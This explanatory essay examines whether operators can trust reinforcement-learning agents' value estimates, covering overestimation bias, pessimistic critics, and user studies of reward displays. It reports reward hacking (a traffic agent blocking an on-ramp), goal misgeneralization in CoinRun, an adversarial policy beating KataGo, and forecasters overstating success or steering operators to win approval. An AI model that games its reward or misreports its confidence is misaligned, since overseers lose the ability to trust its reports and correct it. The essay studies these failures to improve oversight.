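Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's proposed solution, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest value in the next state according to A, but uses B's value for that action in the target. It reverses the roles when it updates B. If an action ranks first in A because chance errors raised its estimate, there is no reason to expect the same errors in B.

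This method has the opposite bias. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is on average no higher than the value of the best action, and is lower whenever A sometimes picks an inferior one. Suppose the parcel robot chooses its route with A and reads the value from B, each with errors of 5 points. The value it reads averages 84.2, which is below the best route's value of 85 but equals the average true value of the routes it recommends. The double estimate is therefore too low for the best available action but correct on average for the recommended one, which is what the operator needs to know. In bootstrapped learning, however, the underestimation can spread backwards just as overestimation does.

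Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced in 2015, adapts the idea to DQN with almost no extra computation. It takes its second estimate from an older copy of the network, which DQN already keeps. The median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, and the value estimates came much closer to the returns.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured the bias again in 57 games, with five training runs per game. For every action taken during test games, they subtracted the discounted return that followed from the predicted value. On average, Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. It uses an old copy of the network to check the new one's choice of action, but the check is weak because the two copies share most of their errors.

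Their own method trains two sets of values, each with targets from the other. When the two sets shared most of one network, the method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. With two separate networks, the estimates were often too low. Storing experience separately for each network lowered the estimates further, and the agent played much worse. The version with a shared network improved on Double DQN's typical score by 31%, and the version with separate networks by 23%. A developer who wants the best player would therefore choose the version that overestimates more. The bias figures are averages over all the states in a game, so a bias near zero could still result from large errors in opposite directions.

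### Critics that are pessimistic on purpose

For robots and other agents with continuous actions, such as setting a joint's angle, developers usually train an actor and a critic. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic values highly, so it also learns to choose actions that the critic overestimates. TD3, an actor–critic method from 2018, trains two critics towards a target that uses the lower of their two estimates. Nagarajan and colleagues note that this differs from double Q-learning because both critics learn from the same experience and towards the same target.

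Taking the lower estimate can give a value above or below the true one. The biases below assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the last column, the agent takes the lowest estimate for each action and then recommends the action whose lowest estimate is highest.

| Number of critics | One fixed action | Best of 25 equally good actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +9.8 |
| 2, lower estimate | −2.8 | +5.0 |
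| 10, lowest estimate | −7.7 | −2.5 |

With two critics, the pessimism cancels only half of the overestimation, and with ten it overcorrects. Critics trained on the same data share many of their errors, which weakens the correction. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over several estimates to let the designer control the bias. This approach is still common. *VaDar* (2026) calls a group of critics the standard remedy for overestimation and uses ten by default, while *GEM* (2026) takes the minimum over its critics when it computes values.

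Other methods lower each estimate by an amount that depends on its uncertainty. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a reduction that makes the highest adjusted estimate match the true return on average. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives a similar reduction, along with limits on the overestimation. The displayed number could be accurate if the reduction is the right size. But that size depends on how many actions are nearly as good as the best one and how noisy their estimates are, and both change from state to state.

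Pessimism helps in training because it steers the agent away from actions that are rare in its training data. But an operator who sees a pessimistic estimate of 60 on a display can't tell whether the action is poor, or good but rare in the data. The operator would want to reject the action in the first case and perhaps look for more information in the second.

### Why fixed records make it worse

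An agent that keeps acting can correct some overestimates by trying the overvalued action, getting less reward than the critic predicted, and lowering the estimate. An agent that learns from fixed records, as the sepsis agents do, can't do this. If the critic overvalues a dose that doctors almost never gave, the records have too few cases to correct the estimate, and the agent keeps recommending that dose.

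A simple case in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) can be adapted to drug doses. Suppose a drug's benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to 0 at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited records, spread evenly over all doses, and fits a straight line through zero. The line is within 1.5 points of the truth over 99% of the range, but it peaks at the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the real benefit is zero. Fitting a second line to a different half of the records gives the same line and so the same wrong prediction.

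They then built a more realistic simulation, in which refugees were assigned to 43 American locations so that more of them would find work. Employment depended on the refugee and on the location but not on the match between them, so no assignment that filled every location could beat a random one. The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 others, and then used the same models to estimate how much employment would rise. The models had passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration, but they predicted gains of around 60%. Retraining on resampled data reduced the false gain for some types of model but not for another. Weighting the recorded outcomes, as off-policy evaluation does, gave estimates that were right on average but too noisy to be useful.

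The result shows that a model can be well calibrated on past decisions and still be far too optimistic about its own recommendations, because optimization selects for the rare cases in which the model is wrong. As the researchers say, the result doesn't prove that real refugee-matching systems fail.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this by lowering the values of actions that the agent favours and the records seldom contain. In the simplest case, where the critic stores a separate number for each state and action, each update gives

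Q̂(s, a) = target − α × (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses the action, β(a|s) is how often the action occurs in the records for that state, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the agent always chooses a certain dose. The penalty is 1 point if doctors gave that dose half the time and 49 points if they gave it 2% of the time, however well those patients did. The lower values then pass back to earlier states through bootstrapping.

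Such strong pessimism causes trouble when the agent later acts and learns from new experience, because real returns are far above its estimates. Cal-QL, which Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore stops lowering values once they reach the estimated value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the records. The "Cal" stands for "calibrated", which here means only that the values don't fall below this floor, not that they match average returns.

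### Re-estimating the recommended action

A developer who wants to display an accurate estimate has to compare the critic's estimates with real outcomes, not just with its training targets. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) trained a critic for a language model that solves mathematics problems. When the targets included the critic's own earlier estimates, the critic soon explained almost all of the variation in them. According to the paper, such a good fit doesn't imply that the critic predicts returns accurately. Using the final reward as the target removed the bias introduced by the earlier estimates and made training more stable.

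*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses a more direct check, which could also supply the number on a display. It stops a language model partway through an answer, has the model complete the answer several times from that point, and uses the fraction of successful completions as the reference value. The paper reports that the critic gives similar values to all the points within one answer, a problem it calls value flattening. Training pushes the values together because every point in an answer has the same target, the final result. A flattened estimate would not fall much when the model makes a mistake halfway through, even if it were right on average.

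The parcel robot could do something similar in a simulator. It would choose a route with its critic, then run new simulations of that route and display their average return. Selection would not inflate this number as long as the choice used none of the new runs. This takes a lot of computation, because even an average of 100 runs on the short route has a standard error of 5.9 points. The simulator also has to be realistic, because new runs repeat any mistake built into it.

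Where no simulator exists, developers can set aside some of the records and train a second critic on them, only to evaluate the agent's existing policy. This critic doesn't need pessimism, since no actor is trained to maximize its values, and its targets don't require a maximum over actions. Its values can still be wrong for actions that are rare in the records, and, as in the straight-line example, a second model of the same form may repeat the error exactly. A model of a different form would help more, though not as much as new outcomes of the recommended action.

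When a display ranks 25 equally good doses whose estimates have errors of 5 points, the top estimate is on average 9.8 points too high and the second is 7.6 too high. If the display re-estimates only the top dose, that estimate usually drops and the second dose appears to be clearly better. The display should therefore re-estimate every dose it lists. If the operator then switches to the dose with the highest new estimate, that estimate will again tend to be too high, and the operator would need another fresh estimate for that dose.

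## Errors the estimate cannot reveal: wrong rewards and unfamiliar situations

Re-estimating the recommended action's value removes the inflation that comes from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates. It doesn't help if the reward leaves out something the operator cares about, or if the situation is unlike any the agent has learned from. A bad recommendation can then have a high estimate, which contradicts the second and third premises of the argument for showing the estimate.

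### The agent's own choice always ranks first

If an agent recommends the action with the highest Q-value, its recommendation always appears first in a list ranked by Q-value. A parcel robot that recommends the short route must have given it a higher Q-value than the long one, whichever route is actually better. The order of the list therefore gives the operator no evidence beyond the recommendation itself. Actor–critic agents are a partial exception, because the actor can choose an action that the critic doesn't rate highest.

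Operators can still learn something from the size of the top estimate, mostly about the situation. If a storm has damaged both routes, the better one might have an estimated value of only 20. Such a low estimate is a reason to consider options outside the agent's list, such as sending a van, but it isn't evidence that the robot picked the wrong route. If the list includes staying at the depot, with an estimated value of 0, the top estimate can't be negative, however dangerous the roads are.

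The gap between the top two estimates is more useful. If the estimates for the parcel robot's two routes have independent errors of 5 points, the gap averages 3.2 points when the robot recommends the wrong route and 11.0 when it recommends the right one. A dispatcher who checked every run with a gap below 5 points would check 23% of runs and find 78% of the wrong recommendations. But this method depends on the errors being small and random. If the critic was trained on no crashes on the short route and values it at 95, the gap is 10 points in favour of the wrong route, and the dispatcher won't check.

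Using several critics can help if they learned from different data. If five critics gave the short route values of 95, 91, 88, 60 and 40, their disagreement would be a good reason to look at the map. But five critics that all learned from records without crashes would all give the route 95.

The operator can also watch the estimate over time. A sharp fall that no reward accounts for means either bad luck or an earlier estimate that was too high. If the robot's estimate starts at 95 and drops to 40 when its camera picks up the first crater, the dispatcher can still stop the robot. With a drug dose, the estimate may not fall until it is too late to intervene.

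### A correct forecast of the wrong reward

A value estimate predicts the reward that the designers wrote down. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls this the proxy reward and distinguishes it from the true reward, which reflects what people want. The paper defines reward hacking as a case in which an action's proxy reward is far above its true reward. An agent that maximizes the proxy may then favour that action.

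Suppose the parcel robot's long route crosses a stream, and water ruins the parcel on 40% of runs. The robot earns +100 for arriving even with a ruined parcel, which is worth nothing to the customer.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the display | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Average return in the robot's records | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Value if a ruined parcel earns nothing | 75.2 | 45.0 |

The robot recommends the long route because it estimates that route's value as 9.8 points higher, but the route is worth 30.2 points less to the customer. A tester who compares the estimate of 85 with recorded returns finds no error, and more data, more critics and better simulations would confirm the estimate.

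*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy reward can go wrong. Designers can include the right considerations but weight them badly, such as by subtracting only 5 points for a ruined parcel. They can use a poor measure of the right concept, such as counting a parcel as delivered when the robot's position matches the address. They can also measure the right thing in too few places. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the proxy measured speed only near a motorway merge. The true reward fell abruptly when the researchers trained more capable models, so a weaker model's good performance would have been a poor guide to a stronger model's.

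*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes another traffic simulation, in which the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true aim was short journeys. The agent parked its car on the on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars behind it waiting forever. For example, if 18 cars drive at 30 metres per second while 2 stand still, the average speed is 27, but if letting those 2 merge slows everyone to 22, the average drops to 22. A display would correctly show a higher value for blocking the ramp.

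Published rewards for self-driving cars have a similar problem with crashes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If the car crashes on one trip in ten, driving has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours driving over staying parked. It does so whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

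*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) made this kind of calculation for nine published reward functions. It estimated how many kilometres per collision a car must manage before the reward favours driving over not moving. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. According to the paper, developers can start from a good policy, or add temporary rewards and remove them later, instead of using leniency about collisions, which can be defended as a way to encourage a learning agent to gain driving experience. A positive value from any of these reward functions would give an operator almost no evidence of safety.

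Designers can look for such faults before they train the agent. Muslimani and colleagues compare a person's ranking of some possible outcomes with the ranking that the reward implies. Without ties, their score is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. In the driving example, a cautious person would rank staying parked above a one-in-ten chance of a crash, but the reward ranks it below. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

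Raising the penalty for a crash to 100 lowers the value of the risky trip to −1 and brings the score to 1, but the car would still take a trip with a crash risk of up to 9%. The check covers only outcomes that somebody thinks to include. Even so, in a study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that access to the score led to a 41% higher success rate in choosing rewards that trained good agents.

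### When the choice and the estimate fail together

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

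The critic's estimates contained much the same error. The researchers compared its output on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimated value was far higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An operator watching the estimate would have seen it rise as the agent moved past the coin.

The actor and the critic failed in slightly different ways. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The displayed value would have fallen at that point, correctly warning operators that the agent was behaving oddly, though the drop had nothing to do with the missed coin.

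A tester could discover the CoinRun error by recording returns in the new levels, because the agent never receives the points that the critic predicts. The same test would not reveal the parcel robot's error, because the robot does receive its points. Retraining can also correct a misgeneralized goal, but the developers have to know which part of the training data was too uniform. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures.

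The same kind of failure occurs in programs that play far better than any person. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, has a value network that learned to estimate its chance of winning by training on games KataGo played against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the researchers judge much stronger than the best human players.

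In these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss, and in some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. An operator who relied on it would have had almost no time to intervene.

Ordinary calibration tests could easily miss such a weakness. Suppose a program wins 99% of the games in which it displays 99%. If one in a thousand of those games were instead against an opponent that always beats it, its win rate at that number would fall only to 98.9%. The researchers looked for a worst case, and according to the paper, nobody was known to have exploited the weakness before, despite years of public use. The 97.3% therefore doesn't show how often KataGo misjudges normal games.

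More search helped KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. To counter this opponent, KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against one updated version. But a slightly different version of the opponent, produced by further training, won 47% of 400 games against an updated KataGo with a larger search.

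DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made a similar error without facing a specially trained opponent. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and lost the fourth. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's account of the match, reports that AlphaGo was in a strong position for the first half of that game. Commentators praised Lee's move 78 and identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis, who led the team, on the value network's output: "It was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87."

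A perfectly calibrated program loses 30% of the games in which it estimates a 70% chance of winning, so one such loss is not evidence of poor calibration. It matters more that AlphaGo's estimate stayed high after the mistake and fell only after AlphaGo had made four moves, counting the mistake.

In the fifth game, AlphaGo again made what looked like a terrible blunder: its move 58 lost a group of its own stones. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on that game, Fan examined the program's data and found that its win rate had barely changed. It was above 70% by move 68, and AlphaGo won. An observer would have seen a strange move and a steady win rate in both games, although the move was a serious mistake in the fourth and did little harm in the fifth.

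### When a high number earns approval

If an agent earns reward whenever the operator approves its plan, it can earn more by overstating the chance of success. Suppose the dispatcher approves every run with a stated chance of at least 80%. A robot with a real chance of 60% then earns the reward only if it states 80% or more.

An ordinary critic has no such incentive, because its developers train it to predict returns and the display shows its output directly. The problem arises when the agent chooses the number it states, as a language model does when it writes down its confidence. It can also arise if developers keep whichever agents win approval most often.

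The standard reply is a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to both the forecast and the outcome, in such a way that honesty has the highest expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write the condition as

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every report p

where q is the probability that the forecaster believes and S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p. The rule is strictly proper if any other report scores worse. The squared penalty behind the Brier score meets this condition, because its expected value is

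q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and only the second term depends on the report. For the robot with a 60% chance, stating 80% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. Not every plausible rule works. If the robot's score were simply the probability it had given to whatever happened, its expected score would be 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when it claims to be certain. Some developers train language models to state calibrated probabilities with proper rules.

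The penalty also has to outweigh the benefit of approval. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback from the hall's owner. If the mayor rents the hall at a 50% chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 40%, reporting 50% lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.01 under the squared rule. Any kickback worth more than that makes exaggerating profitable.

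Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which adjusts the forecaster's pay to offset what he or she gains from the decision. The mayor could deduct the value of the kickback whenever the ceremony goes to the hall. The rule requires knowing the forecaster's interests, although rough knowledge is enough to limit how far the forecast can depart from what the forecaster believes. Designers of an AI agent at least know the reward they wrote, but as the CoinRun agents showed, a trained agent may pursue something else.

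The mayor sees whether it rains in either case, but a dispatcher sees only the result of the chosen route, which gives the forecaster another reason to mislead. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this with an example from a paper by Othman and Sandholm. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the operator takes whichever has the higher forecast. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If both forecasts are honest, the operator takes the better action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster instead states 20% for the better action, the operator takes the worse one, and the honest 25% forecast for that action gives a higher expected score of −0.56.

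The forecaster gains because the worse action is more predictable. A proper scoring rule, meant to prevent inflated estimates, can therefore make the estimate for a good action too low. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the operator always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several known fixes, including compensation rules and choosing actions partly at random so that every action has some chance of being tested. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, even rarely. His solution uses two forecasters and scores each one by subtracting the other's score from its own. Steering the operator towards a predictable action then raises both forecasters' original scores equally, so neither gains. If one forecasts 20% for the better action, the other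 forecasts the true 50%, and the operator goes by the higher forecast, the dishonest forecaster can expect to score 0.22 less than the honest one.

In a toy environment, training on this difference improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If they make the same mistake, both score zero and the operator sees them agree.

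*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most research on scoring rules also assumes a forecast doesn't change what it predicts. Operators break this assumption if they watch low-rated runs more closely and prevent some failures. Suppose the true chance of success is 90% minus a fifth of the percentage on the display. A display of 75% would then match the true chance. But the average squared penalty is lowest at a display of about 71%, when the true chance is about 76%, because operators supervise more closely when the number is lower, which makes the outcome more predictable.

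Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never the honest one when forecasts influence outcomes in this way. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. For forecasts with only two outcomes, such as success and failure, they show how to design scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, provided the forecast has limited influence. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

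Even a perfect scoring rule would only make an agent report what it has learned. KataGo's value network learned to predict the results of its games and was never rewarded for pleasing anyone, yet it still showed a 99% chance of winning in games it was about to lose.

### High values that expose a wrong objective

A high value on an obviously bad action can be very useful to an operator who knows better. If a traffic engineer sees a car stop on an on-ramp, the cause could be a faulty sensor or a poor choice by the actor. If the display also gives stopping the highest value of all the options, the engineer has good reason to suspect the reward or the critic. The recommendation alone would not distinguish between these causes. This use of the display doesn't require the second premise to hold, because the engineer is using the high value as a clue to the fault.

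The CoinRun researchers used the critic this way when they compared its values with and without the coin. An operator could do the same with the parcel robot by comparing the critic's values for arriving with a dry parcel and with a soaked one. If the two are equal, either the reward ignores water damage or the critic hasn't learned about it. The operator can discover this before the robot ruins any parcels, but only if someone thinks to test for water damage.

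An operator who disagrees with an estimate may also be the one who is wrong. A Go expert who took AlphaGo's steady estimate after move 58 as proof of a fault would have been mistaken. And many wrong rewards produce plausible numbers. Someone who hasn't heard about the stream would see nothing suspicious in estimates of 85 for the long route and 75.2 for the short one. Experiments with users would have to test whether people notice such faults in practice.

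If the operator doesn't know enough to disagree with the agent, a separately trained critic might supply the missing knowledge. It may rank another action above the one the agent recommends, but its usefulness depends on how it differs from the agent's own critic. If both learned from the same reward and records, the separate critic will mainly catch random errors.

A second value network trained on different experience can help in unfamiliar situations. In the games that KataGo lost, its opponent's value network had learned from games against KataGo, and its predictions were less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly. Separate training alone is less reassuring, because separately trained programs can share a weakness. Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong Go programs. Those percentages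 are low, but people who learned the opponent's method used it to beat several separately developed programs.

A critic can reveal a wrong reward only if it predicts something other than that reward. A critic trained on customers' ratings of their parcels might value the recommended long route at 45 and the short one at 75.2, and the dispatcher would see the conflict. The developers may have too few ratings to train the robot but enough to check it. Keeping the ratings out of the robot's training also stops it from learning to exploit the rating critic's errors.

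## Do people find an agent's faults when they see its predicted rewards?

The most direct test would be to show an agent's value estimates to one group of operators but not another, mix good recommendations with bad ones, and count how many bad ones each group rejects. None of the closest experiments did all of this. Most measured how well people understood an agent, which is easier to test because the researchers know how they trained it. In one, people looked for known faults, and in another, researchers counted how often clinicians agreed with an AI's recommendations. But people can understand an agent well and still miss its mistakes, and those who agree with it more often may be accepting bad recommendations.

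### Splitting the value by type of reward

Several of these experiments use bars that split the value by type of reward, a technique called reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate estimate for each type, and these add up to the usual value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The sum is correct only if every part assumes the same later decisions. If each of the parcel robot's bars assumed the best route for its own type of reward, the bars at the depot would show +100 for arriving, −4.8 for moves and 0 for craters. They would add up to 95.2, which is more than either route is worth.

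Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars with 124 people at Oregon State University. In their strategy game, the agent attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw the reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps (heat maps of the parts of the input that most affected each bar), and a fourth also saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

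People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, wrote better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). The effect was modest, since the reported statistics imply that the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. Only the group that saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw just the game.

The descriptions also revealed who had noticed a flaw in the agent's values. The bars for damage to friendly units were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another option. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to the training method, SARSA, which moves each estimate towards

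r + γ Q̂(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. During training the agent sometimes acted at random in order to explore, so its estimates included the cost of random attacks on friends. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same.

Suppose one of the four objects is always a friendly fort, attacking it loses 100 points, and the agent acts at random one time in ten. It then attacks the fort at random on 2.5% of its decisions. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, these future attacks would lower every value by 22.5 points in a long game, even though the trained agent would never lose those points.

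All eight participants who described this flaw had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference and half the participants saw them, the chance of such a split would be about 0.3%. The evidence is weaker than that figure makes it look, because this flaw was only one of 18 categories of comment that the researchers counted. About seven in eight of the people who saw the bars didn't mention the flaw, but some of them may have noticed it, since nobody had asked them to look for faults.

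The flaw was in the agent's estimates, and the researchers considered its actual choices good, so noticing the flaw would not have prevented a bad attack. Noticing it could still help an operator, who might otherwise intervene because of a low estimate. No group saw the total value on its own, so the experiment can't show how much splitting it helped people. But the flaw would have been very hard to see in a single total, which combines the excessive penalty with all the other rewards.

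Better descriptions did not come with better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At three others, people with no explanation predicted best and people with both bars and maps predicted worst. At one of those three, the simple rule of attacking the weakest enemy gave the right answer, while some participants with more information tried to use all of it.

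The group with both displays ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although participants had eight minutes for most decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the combined display also imposed a disproportionately high mental load. An operator with a few seconds to approve a recommendation would probably benefit less from the bars than these participants did.

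### Working out what the agent is rewarded for

An operator who can tell which reward an agent is maximizing may notice that it is the wrong one. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained driving agents with different rewards on a simulated motorway. One agent earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while another earned the most for speeding up. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities. Another experiment used agents that played Pacman.

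Some participants saw reward bars for selected moments, and others saw the moments without bars. The moments were either situations that the agent often met or ones selected by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. On the motorway, the researchers defined the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

At the parcel robot's depot, the importance is 85 − 75.2 = 9.8. A display could use importance to choose which decisions an operator should review, even without showing the values themselves. But the selection would then depend on the critic. If the critic's training had included no crashes and it assigned both routes a value of 95, the depot's importance would be zero, and the operator would probably never review the robot's choice there.

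The bars helped participants identify the agents' priorities more than HIGHLIGHTS did, though using both helped further when the agents differed only slightly. The task suited the bars because their labels named the same reward types that participants had to rank. In the Pacman experiment, the researchers had also determined the correct answers partly by looking at each agent's Q-values, so participants who read Q-values off the bars were using some of the same evidence.

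Reward bars show how much reward the critic predicts, but not the events that would produce it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) added short simulations of the agent's chosen action and its second choice. Each simulation ran for seven steps so that viewers could see the car's two possible paths separate. In two experiments with driving agents, people who saw both the simulations and the bars understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one or the other.

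Predicted rewards were much less informative when they weren't split by type. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people online to identify which of these goals an agent had. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. One kind described and plotted the agent's predicted rewards for the next 40 steps.

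| What people saw | Goals identified correctly (25% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People who saw the predicted rewards did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life received −0.5 points for every step it stayed alive, so it was the only one to predict negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, but identified the other three goals only about 30% of the time.

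The minus sign was a clue only because of how the researchers wrote the reward. If they had given the agent a bonus for each lost life, it would have had much the same goal but would have predicted positive rewards. Even when people could see the minus sign, they failed about half the time to recognize that the agent was trying to lose.

People's confidence did not indicate whether they had understood the predicted rewards. Those who felt confident or very confident were right 37% of the time, and those who felt unconfident or very unconfident were right 35% of the time. Participants rated this explanation as the hardest of the four to understand. Some wrote that the survey or the explanations had confused them, so clearer instructions might have produced better results.

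Septon and colleagues found that reward bars were more useful than a selection of the agent's behaviour, whereas Towers and colleagues found that a video of the agent's behaviour was more useful than its predicted rewards. The labels on the bars probably explain much of this difference. People who see a bar marked "eating ghosts" can almost read the goal from it, but people who see only the size and timing of future rewards have to work out what could be producing them.

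### Plain values compared with words

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the simplest display, in which the user sees one number for each option. Their 81 participants watched an agent move past coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, to reach a green square. After a practice round, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down in two new maps. One group received average Q-values for the two paths, and another received a heat map of the values. A third received explanations in words, such as a warning that one path passed close to dangerous blue obstacles. The last group saw only which way the agent had gone.

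| Explanation | People who got both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Words | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Q-values | 14 of 21 (66.7%) |
| Heat map of values | 12 of 19 (63.2%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55.0%) |

Only the group with explanations in words did significantly better than the group with none. The experiment was too small to show that Q-values are useless, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from about 18 percentage points worse than no explanation to 41 points better. But it suggests that people made little use of them. When participants gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of those with explanations in words drew on the kinds of information the explanations contained. Only 28% of those with Q-values and 21% of those with heat maps did so, and many relied instead on the agent's earlier behavior.

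Participants could see from the predicted rewards which path the agent preferred on one map, but not that blue squares were dangerous. Knowing that would have helped them predict the agent's path on the next map.

The advantage of words may also come partly from splitting the value by source of reward. To produce the explanations, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each source and compared the predictors' outputs along the two paths, so the explanations contained much the same kind of information as reward bars. Nobody in the experiment saw that information as numbers, so the results can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the split.

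The agent in this experiment had no deliberate faults. Predicting what an agent will do helps an operator who has to work around it, but an operator who must approve its recommendations already knows what it proposes and needs to know whether the proposal is good.

### Searching for faults with a structured review

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, showed people an agent with known faults and asked them to find as many as they could. The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched the agent play a version of StarCraft II in which each side buys troops to attack the other's bases along two lanes.

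The agent chose its purchases by searching ahead. It started from its 20 most promising purchases and considered up to 10 replies to each. One neural network predicted the resulting game state, and the agent repeated this for one more round with fewer options. Another network then estimated the probability of each of eight outcomes, four of which were wins for the agent. The display showed five of the 20 purchases, with pictures of the predicted states and a win probability for each.

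The display contained ten faults, five in the estimated outcomes and five in the predicted states. In one case, the estimated chance of winning was over 99% if the agent bought one marine and 0.1% if it bought two. In another, a prediction that the agent would win appeared next to a picture showing that it had lost a base, which ends the game in defeat. In one of the faulty states, a damaged base regained its health, which the rules don't allow.

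These faults are easier to find than many that an operator might face, because they contradict the rules of the game or something else on the screen. A player can spot them without knowing the true chance of winning. There is no such contradiction if a critic overestimates every similar purchase by the same amount or accurately predicts the wrong reward.

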